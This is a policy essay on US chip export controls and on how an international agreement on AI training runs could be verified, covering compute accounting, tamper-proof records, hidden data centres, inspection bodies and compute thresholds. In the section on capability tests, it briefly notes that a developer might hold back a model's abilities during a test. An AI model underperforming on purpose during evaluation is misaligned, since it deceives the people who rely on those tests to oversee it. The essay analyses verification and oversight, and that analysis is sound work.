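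These reversals have weakened the controls more than any known failure of verification. Smugglers may have moved 140,000 chips in 2024, but the government approved more than six times as many for sale in the first months of 2026. Such reversals are easier when nobody has said what the controls should achieve, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the lack of a clear aim the more fundamental uncertainty. If the aim is to keep China a fixed number of years behind, officials should expect to move the limits as chips improve, but if it is to deny China a capability altogether, allowing the H200 was a mistake.

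China is also making its own AI chips to replace American ones. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall. These figures do not show how powerful the chips are. Townhall blames American restrictions for the growth, but Beijing kept American chips out even when Washington allowed their sale, so relaxing the controls might not win the market back. Each Huawei chip that replaces an Nvidia chip also puts computing power beyond the location checks, because Huawei has no reason to make its chips respond to an American server.

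## What could be verified in an agreement on AI development?

American chip controls are meant to keep computing power out of China. Under an agreement on AI development, the United States and China would both keep their chips, and each would want to know what the other was doing with them.

AI is hard to inspect because its civilian and military uses are difficult to tell apart (low distinguishability) and companies and armed forces depend on the same chips (high integration). A large data centre is easy to see because it needs as much electricity as a town and rows of cooling equipment. The work inside is much harder to identify, because those chips can train a language model, forecast the weather or analyse intercepted messages. Daley, in War on the Rocks, places AI data centres somewhere between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where lawful work hides forbidden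 work.

A rule based on a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the rule applies, would be easier to verify than a ban on dangerous models. Inspectors would only have to measure the operations, whereas a ban would require somebody to decide which models are dangerous. Daley gives the example of an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a threshold in advance and let monitors follow it. This section uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

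This rule gives each side warning of what the other is building without limiting anyone's progress. Daley thinks both might want that if neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would rather not disclose its work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Monitors have to confirm that declared work is what the developer says it is, and that nobody is doing large-scale undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Nuclear inspectors similarly distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration.

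### Counting chips and hours

Each country would begin by declaring its AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately, because it needs access for inspectors but no new technology.

New chips are fairly easy to add to the count. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre. The monitors would also need access to the factories that supply Huawei.

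An accurate count limits how much computing the declared sites can do. For H100s at full speed (989.5 trillion operations a second), a run at the threshold takes at least

10²⁶ ÷ (989.5 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

Real runs take longer, because chips don't work at full speed for months on end. The monitors can then draw up accounts, much as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − confirmed work − confirmed idle time

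If the result is below 28 million, nobody completed a secret run above the threshold in those data centres during that period. This method is called compute accounting, and it gets harder as the number of chips grows.

| H100 chips covered | Chip-hours in 90 days | Share needed for a secret run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 216 million | 13% |
| 1 million | 2.16 billion | 1.3% |
| 5 million | 10.8 billion | 0.26% |

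Monitors could rule out a prohibited training run at one company even if a tenth of its chip-hours were unexplained. For a country with five million chips, they would have to account for more than 99.7 per cent of chip-hours. IAEA inspectors face the same problem at large reprocessing plants, where a small percentage error in measuring nuclear material exceeds the amount needed for a bomb. A violator could also spread the run over several quarters, so monitors would have to carry unexplained chip-hours forward from one quarter to the next.

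Power meters help confirm that chips are idle. According to Scher and Thiergart's report, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a hall of idle chips should be easy to spot from its low power draw. But a meter cannot show what busy chips are computing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that nobody has published a study of how often someone relying on power data alone would mistake climate modelling or other heavy computing for AI training.

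Software identifies AI training more accurately if it also has data on network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody was trying to fool them. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If a site runs 1,000 jobs, ten of them are training runs, and the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions, it will flag about 59 jobs, of which only nine or ten are training runs. Monitors could use the flags to choose which jobs to examine more closely.

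### Checking the declared work

A developer could hide a training run by describing it as something else. Monitors therefore need records that nobody can alter afterwards, and a way to check those records without learning the developer's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from a group based at Oxford, describes the main tools.

1. While a job runs, a device takes regular snapshots of the model, along with the code and data in use.
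2. The device turns each snapshot into a cryptographic commitment, a short string that would come out differently if anyone changed the snapshot. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the contents. The developer keeps the snapshots and sends the other country only the strings.
3. Later, the monitors pick some of the strings at random. The developer sends the matching snapshots, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
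4. Computers there recalculate the strings, to confirm that these are the original files. They then repeat the work between one snapshot and the next, and report whether the result matches.

Monitors need fewer samples when a larger share of a company's records is false. A company with 100,000 chips that disguised a secret run as ordinary work would have to falsify 13 per cent of its records for the quarter. Twenty random samples would have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one false record. If the company had a million chips, the same run would require falsifying only 1.3 per cent of its records, and monitors would need about 230 samples for a 95 per cent chance. If each sample covered an hour's work by 1,000 chips, a neutral centre with 1,000 chips could repeat all 230 in about ten days.

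Several problems remain unsolved. Repeating a computation on different chips can give slightly different results, so monitors have to allow some tolerance, which a developer could exploit to cheat. A developer could also design the code or data to pass the test. Or it could claim that a job took 10,000 chip-hours when an efficient version takes 7,000, and use the other 3,000 in secret. To catch this, monitors have to know how fast each kind of job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

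The device that makes the records is another weak point. Some leading AI chips already have confidential computing, a feature that lets them process data without showing it to the machine's owner. But a rival government would have to trust the chip's designer, and Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A built-in meter that counted operations would have the same drawback, and Ansari reports that no working prototype exists. Ansari cites one estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

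The recording device could instead go outside the chip, for example in the network cables between chips. The two countries could build and examine a simple device of this kind together. Harack and colleagues think this might take as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. They expect a determined state could get around devices of either type until researchers make substantial progress.

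Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that needs no records. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and limit how much data could enter or leave each group. Chips in a large training run have to keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, one exchange over a link limited to a megabyte a second would take more than 11 days. The same link could carry over 150,000 words of text a second, so the chips could still answer users' questions. A single group working alone would need 25 years to reach the threshold. However, developers are finding ways to train with fewer exchanges, which would make the limit less effective.

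### Searching for undeclared data centres

Inspectors visiting declared sites can check that the seals are intact, that the chips match the register and that nobody has added cables around the recording devices. They can't find undeclared data centres this way. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that most concentrate on declared chips. They think efforts to find hidden chips will fail first as the threshold falls.

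Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just small enough to escape notice could therefore complete a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations in about 117 days at full speed, though it would probably take longer in practice. A country could also split the work among several smaller sites, and Scher and Thiergart think monitors might have to cover sites with only 5,000 chips.

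Electricity use on the grid can also help reveal a hidden site, unless the site generates its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

Sales records can show how many chips are missing. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It identified the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, enough to fill 14 sites of 10,000 chips each.

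People may be the best source of evidence. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three layers of verification, alongside the devices on and around the chips. These three layers need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 200 employees had a 1 per cent chance a year of reporting a hidden data centre, the chance of at least one report in a given year would be 87 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for 20 employees. Smaller sites are therefore harder to find this way too.

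### What the checks give away

Each check also gives a rival some information that has nothing to do with the threshold.

| Check | What a rival could learn | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | How much computing power the country has, and where | Yes, if inspectors get access |
| Power data | When data centres are busy or out of service | Yes, but it cannot identify the work |
| Commitments | How often a laboratory runs experiments | In part, though a state could probably defeat today's devices |
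| Re-running samples | The model itself, if the neutral centre is not secure | No, because nobody has built a neutral centre |
| Inspections | The layout of sites, and perhaps which ones do military work | Yes, if inspectors get access |
| Search for hidden sites | Once a government makes an accusation, what its spies know | Yes, but it is unreliable for small sites |

Daley argues that the problems make one another worse. Better analysis makes it easier to spot a forbidden run, but it also lets a rival infer more from the same harmless-looking data. A year of commitments, combined with power readings and job advertisements, might reveal when a laboratory will release its next model. Before sharing data, a government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could extract from it. If it shares less for this reason, more uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement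 can demand stricter checks.

Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what the monitors collected and kept. The neutral data centre is meant to do this by letting only the result of each test leave the building. In Daley's view, no such system has been proven able to withstand a hostile state. The test-ban talks of 1963 failed over a similar difficulty.

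Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This judgement rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, rating verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same effort.

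Ansari's review of 20 hardware mechanisms suggests that five years may be optimistic. The mechanisms that a treaty needs most, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are the least mature. By the time they are ready, the chip industry may have spread beyond the few companies whose dominance now makes it easy to monitor.

### Who would inspect?

Two papers from Uppsala's April 2026 research sprint examine who carries out the checks in existing agreements. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) and *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) use the same data on 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. The first counts 33 treaties in the data and the second counts 31, but their percentages agree.

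| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body that the treaty created | 5% for both kinds of body together | 26% |
| An existing outside organisation | | 21% |

Two countries can inspect each other, but 190 countries would need thousands of separate arrangements. A standing body avoids this, and governments find it harder to dismiss its findings as a rival's propaganda. Standing bodies also hold 9 of the 13 challenge-inspection rights in the data, although they run only 21 per cent of the mechanisms. These are formal rights, and no government has ever used the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

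Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that standing bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight or nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors do. They take this as a model for AI. The difference may depend more on what is being inspected than on who inspects it, since the IAEA has to monitor nuclear plants all year, while New START teams made short visits to count missiles.

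From these data they propose a new organisation. It would resemble the OPCW in how it deals with industry and the test-ban network in how it gathers evidence, with three layers:

- A monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in the use of cloud services, and measurements that data centres volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the network found something odd or a member asked.
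- A large enough anomaly would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to make an accusation.

The automatic trigger addresses a weakness of the chemical treaty, but it would need a low rate of false alarms. Scher and Thiergart's report gives an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. If each set off a false alarm in 1 per cent of months, inspectors would make 60 needless visits a year. At 5 per cent they would make 300, more than the OPCW's planned 200 industry inspections. A trigger also would not force a country to admit inspectors. Russia and Iran both turned inspectors away, and the United States and China are at least as hard to compel.

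Staffing would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting smaller, with governments overseeing AI laboratories directly while diplomats prepare an international body. This may be more practical, but the Uppsala data offer little evidence for it because they cover how states check one another, not how a government checks a company.

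### The case against a treaty

The optimists and their critics disagree most about whether governments would accept these checks. In the 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker went through the likely objections and found that states had accepted something comparable in each case. For example, a government might not want to reveal where its data centres are, but nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were, and the superpowers gave each other lists of their missile bases. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards.

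Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited system that they could expand quickly. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker concedes that governments have cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, and may not accept the same burdens.

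Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, argues that there can be "No IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can visit plants and weigh material, whereas anyone can copy a model in seconds. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion weights, which somebody could train on rented computers while an observer could not tell the training from a weather forecast. Koonin is right about such a model, but the sample rule would not cover it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data. Training this model on 15 trillion fragments would therefore take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. Koonin's objection becomes much stronger if models of that size turn out to be dangerous.

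Koonin also doubts that governments would keep their word. In his view, states comply only when they give up little by doing so, and voters and industries would not forgo AI's military advantages, better medicine and higher productivity for long. This is a serious argument against a cap on development. It has less force against a rule that only requires developers to declare their work, because they can declare a medical model without giving it up. Koonin himself recommends transparency and accountability among the leading developers, which is close to a declaration rule within one country.

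Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any agreement on AI development that includes China. They expect that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while Chinese officials would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that because China is behind, it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone down. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and expertise instead.

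They also maintain that inspectors cannot count GPU-hours, model weights or engineering talent. They note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section of the article that contains this claim. The claim is probably right about weights and talent, but inspectors can count chips, and multiplying chips by hours gives GPU-hours. Denying chips to a country also depends on checking chips, but without that country's cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the existing controls leak badly.

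Panda and McKeon believe that AI researchers are doing necessary technical work but underestimate politics. In their account, the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, at home and abroad, and the same will probably be true of AI. They still want the technical work done before there is any prospect of a deal, and propose an exchange between verification experts. One precedent is from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments then agreed on verification rules that allowed the Senate to approve two testing treaties from the 1970s.

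### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

No government has yet agreed to let another check its AI development. The nearest thing is an arrangement that Presidents Trump and Xi made at their Washington summit in late September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents to each other. A War on the Rocks (2026) article notes that the agreement has no verification or enforcement, and compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

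Such a channel can work only if each government knows about incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify. If one government stayed silent about an accident, the other could learn of it only through its own intelligence.

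US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This may be the hardest of this year's promises to check, since an outside observer cannot see whether an officer or a program approved an attack.

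The most specific promises are domestic. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

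The companies will choose their own auditors, and none of the announced milestones gives a foreign government access to the results. The auditors will check whether models behave safely and stay out of systems they should not enter, whereas monitors verifying a treaty's declaration rule would count chips and test training records. If auditors also began to check training records, American companies would gain practice in opening their work to outsiders without losing secrets. This would be close to the limited first system that Baker recommends, although China would need one of its own before the two countries could compare records.

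## How can rules keep up with a fast-changing technology?

An agreement that required developers to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the AI models that Anthropic released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of them took less computation than that to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家). Chemical inspectors, missile negotiators and export officials have also had to deal with technology that their rules, as worded, no longer covered. Some could change the rules in months, while others could not change them at all.

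### How Novichok agents got onto the list

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can amend its main text only at a special conference, where a majority of all members must vote in favour and none against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. Members have never amended the main text. Technical or administrative changes to the annexes, which contain the lists of chemicals and the rules for inspectors, need no ratification.

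1. A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. Members have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
4. If somebody objects, the annual conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.
5. The change binds every member 180 days after the director-general announces it.

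The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018, seven months after the poisonings in Salisbury. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the Council recommended the change on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed. Russia objected on 9 April, near the end of the 90-day objection period.

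Russia had meanwhile proposed its own list of five families. Many delegations accepted four of them but doubted that the fifth belonged on Schedule 1, and the Council did not adopt the proposal, according to CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). Burundi objected to that outcome, so both proposals went to the conference. The four governments negotiated over the summer, and Russia submitted a revised proposal in September, according to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020.

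The process took 600 days. Without the objections, the first proposal could have taken effect about eight months earlier. Russia could delay the proposal but not veto it, because two thirds of the members could have outvoted Russia at the conference. This probably made a compromise more attractive. But voting can also make later agreement harder. In June 2018 members voted to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, and that November they could not agree on a final report at their review conference.

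The longest delay in listing Novichok agents came before anyone proposed it. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, published formulas for them in a 2008 book, but no government asked to list them until after someone used one in Salisbury in 2018. A faster listing procedure would not have shortened that ten-year delay.

### What a joint commission can change

Treaties between two states usually let a joint commission make small changes. Under New START, the commission could change the treaty's Protocol and annexes without a new ratification, as long as the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations", according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010). In February 2012, a year after the treaty took effect, the two governments used this power to settle how much telemetry they would exchange, in the Bilateral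 Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012). Telemetry is the data a missile radios to the ground during a test flight.

Commissions have more trouble when new technology affects what the treaty limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles but not against shorter-range ones, and by the 1990s new interceptors had made the two kinds of defence hard to tell apart. The treaty's commission agreed on a dividing line in September 1997. In 2000 the Russian parliament refused to let START II, a treaty cutting both arsenals, take effect until the United States had ratified the 1997 agreements, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. The United States never ratified them, so neither the dividing line nor START II took effect.

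| Rule | Who must agree to a change | What happened | Who delayed or blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules | The Council, or two thirds of the conference after an objection | Novichok agents listed in 600 days | Russia and Burundi delayed it |
| New START Protocol | Both governments, in the commission | Telemetry rules within a year | Nobody, until Russia stopped taking part in 2023 |
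| Missile-defence line | Both governments, then ratification | Agreed in 1997, never in force | The United States did not ratify |
| Wassenaar control lists | All 42 members | Yearly updates, but many additions blocked since 2022 | Russia |
| American chip limits | The US government alone | Limits tightened after one year | Nobody could block it |

Russia delayed or blocked changes in three of the five rows, but it could prevent a change only where the rules required its consent.

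An AI treaty could put its compute threshold in an annex and let a commission update it. But lowering the threshold would open more data centres to inspection, and a government could call that a change to its substantive obligations. Negotiators would therefore have to state in the treaty itself that the commission may lower the threshold, and by how much.

### Bans that need no update

The general purpose criterion, which already made the Salisbury attack a violation, lets the Chemical Weapons Convention cover new poisons without a vote. Chemistry World points out that it also covered the chlorine attacks in Syria, although chlorine is still not on any schedule. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the treaty's statement that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

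Listing a chemical gives the OPCW the right to monitor it, which it lacked for Novichok agents until June 2020. A general clause therefore keeps the ban up to date, but routine checks don't cover a new chemical until it is listed.

Drafters can narrow this gap by listing families of chemicals instead of individual ones. One of the new entries covers every variant of a basic structure in which certain carbon chains have up to ten atoms. The entry covers more than 6,000 chemicals even if only unbranched chains are counted, and adding an atom to a chain within that limit does not take a chemical off the list.

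The EU's AI Act has a similar combination. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it lets the European AI Office designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk too. California considered a weaker version for its 2025 law on advanced AI. The attorney general could have reported that smaller developers posed a danger, but only the legislature could have brought them under the law. The legislature dropped this provision from the final text, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

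Rival governments would find it harder to give anyone the power to designate models under a treaty. The EU's AI Office can do so because companies selling in Europe accept its authority. If an American–Chinese commission had to agree on each designation, either government could protect its own companies by blocking their designation. A general ban without designations or checks would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention.

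### Rules with an end date

Negotiators can also give an agreement an end date, so that governments have to reconsider it. SALT I's freeze on launchers lasted five years, and New START lasted 15, including one five-year extension. Nelson studied 43 negotiations and agreements in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (2013) and found that limiting their scope and duration made them easier to reach but less durable. Governments that are unsure about a technology or a rival may sign a short agreement when they would refuse a long one. That could also explain why short agreements are less durable.

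Nelson recommends agreements with a wide range of terms, including measures that build confidence over time, and cites the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe as a successful example. That judgement looks worse now, because Russia left the treaty ten years later.

An end date pressures governments to act, but if they don't, the rule expires. With a periodic review, the old rule stays in force until they agree on a new one. An outdated rule may still be better than none, especially if inspectors would lose their access when it expired.

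### What happens to a fixed compute threshold

Compute thresholds lose their meaning because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They put the results of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability, C, and fitted the equation

C = k × ln F + b

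Here F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The average value of k in three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold each year, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. A developer could then reach it without declaring anything.

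The estimate is uncertain, mainly because of k. Taken separately, the three Llama generations give central estimates of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older estimate of 3. The table shows how many operations it would take, at different rates, to match the capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | Time until it needs under 10²⁵ |
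|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Never |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 50 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

Even at the slower rate of 3, the threshold would be out of date long before a treaty as long as New START expired.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this is already happening. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said that recent gains had come largely from better algorithms and that a rule based only on 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms. Anthropic said only that most of the year's Claude models fell below the threshold, so the most capable ones may still have exceeded it.

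### Lower the threshold?

The simplest remedy is to lower the compute threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed American rules for large developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, with a government review at least once a year. According to CSIS, Epoch AI knew of three models above 10²⁶ operations as of May 2026 and about 15 more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the lower threshold would cover about six times as many. These counts rely on outside estimates of training compute, which McCandlish says have been too high for Claude models.

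Some experts want to raise the threshold instead. The computation used for the most advanced models has been doubling about every six months, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. The right direction depends on what the rule is for. A threshold meant to give warning of the most advanced models should rise with them, but one meant to catch a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, has to fall as models need less computation to provide that help.

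A falling threshold also makes violations easier to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million hours on an H100 chip at full speed, but one of 2.8 × 10²⁴ takes about 780,000. A thousand chips could finish the smaller run in a little over a month using about a megawatt, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably spot a data centre. If inspectors were accounting for a million chips over 90 days, the share of chip-hours they could leave unexplained would fall from 1.3 per cent to less than 0.04 per cent.

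### Test the models?

Capability tests measure the abilities people are worried about, even in models trained with little computation. But inspectors would need access to each model, and testing can't begin until at least some of the training is done, so tests give less warning than a declaration. A developer might also hold back a model's abilities during a test.

The tests themselves go out of date. Ho and colleagues note that models master most benchmarks within months or years. Their method for detecting a sudden acceleration in AI progress raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average in simulations without acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. A government facing sanctions over a test result would have plenty of grounds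 to dispute it.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they could monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss, which developers already use, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out drawbacks, including that loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

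OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's version of a capability index (137 versus 149), according to IT之家. A rule that restricted models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Companies' loss figures are also hard to compare because they depend on the text a company measures the loss on and how it divides that text into pieces, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

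Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests, outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

### Regulate developers or all their chips?

Anthropic's proposal is also based on the developer, and would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Auditors already check figures like these, and the figures don't change when algorithms improve. But the test leaves out a small company with an efficient model, and a military laboratory has no revenue to report. The test would therefore work better in national law than in a treaty.

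A rule on total chip holdings would be the easiest to check between rivals, since inspectors can count chips. Better algorithms would still let a country do more with the same number of chips, but it could no longer escape the rule by making each training run smaller. However, a cap would also restrict hospitals, weather forecasters and ordinary users of AI, so governments would probably resist it more than a duty to declare large runs.

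Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a rule requiring each company to log all its computing and disclose how much goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company that slows down cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent. They concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat, but think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent.

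An error of that size would not hide a reduction from 66 to 20 per cent. But if a company had a million H100s, 6 per cent of their time over 90 days would be about 130 million chip-hours, enough for four secret runs of 10²⁶ operations. The method is therefore better suited to an agreement to slow AI research than to a ban on particular training runs.

### Too early or too late

Regulators have little evidence to go on when a technology is new, but if they wait, they have to overcome resistance from the companies and governments that already depend on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980.

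The 10²⁶ threshold is an example of an early rule, chosen before there was much evidence for it. It comes from President Biden's order of October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached that number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS finds that most state bills still use its threshold.

Other provisions came late enough to meet organised opposition. Drafts of New York's and California's laws on advanced AI required outside evaluation of models, but legislators removed the requirement from both. It had met fierce opposition in New York. Illinois kept the requirement, so opposition doesn't always succeed.

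Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that governments should act early, because AI companies can change global security faster than states and international organisations can write regulations. Arms Control Today, which published the essay, describes an initiative in which governments, AI companies and security experts would shape the technology together "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints". The idea resembles Altmann's preventive arms control but gives companies a larger role, and AI companies lack the commercial incentive that led chemical companies to help shape their inspection system.

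Sceptics doubt that governments have enough reason to sign, whether they are asked early or late. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, which a country confident of keeping its lead may not have. But this is also a reason to act early, because a government that does not yet know whether it will lead has more reason to accept a rule that would protect it if it fell behind.

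### What flexibility costs

A rule that is easy to change is also easier to weaken. The US government was able to tighten its chip limits within a year, but it was also able to stop sales of the H20 chip to China and allow them again three months later. Removing a nerve agent from the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules would take the same procedure as adding one, so no government can quietly drop a chemical to satisfy its industry.

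Wassenaar works by consensus, which has let Russia block new controls since 2022, though members have still agreed to relax old ones. Anthropic's proposal for a yearly review is unbalanced in a different way, because it calls for safeguards, such as court review, against a regulator that uses too much discretion but mentions none against one that raises the threshold until no company has to comply.

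Negotiators could make the rule easier to tighten than to loosen, for example by letting a commission lower a compute threshold but requiring ratification to raise it. A threshold set too low would then be hard to correct. Suppose a treaty lowered its threshold sixfold every year while algorithms improved only threefold. After three years the threshold would be eight times too low, and inspectors would be spending their time on models that posed no new danger. A government that foresaw this might refuse to sign.
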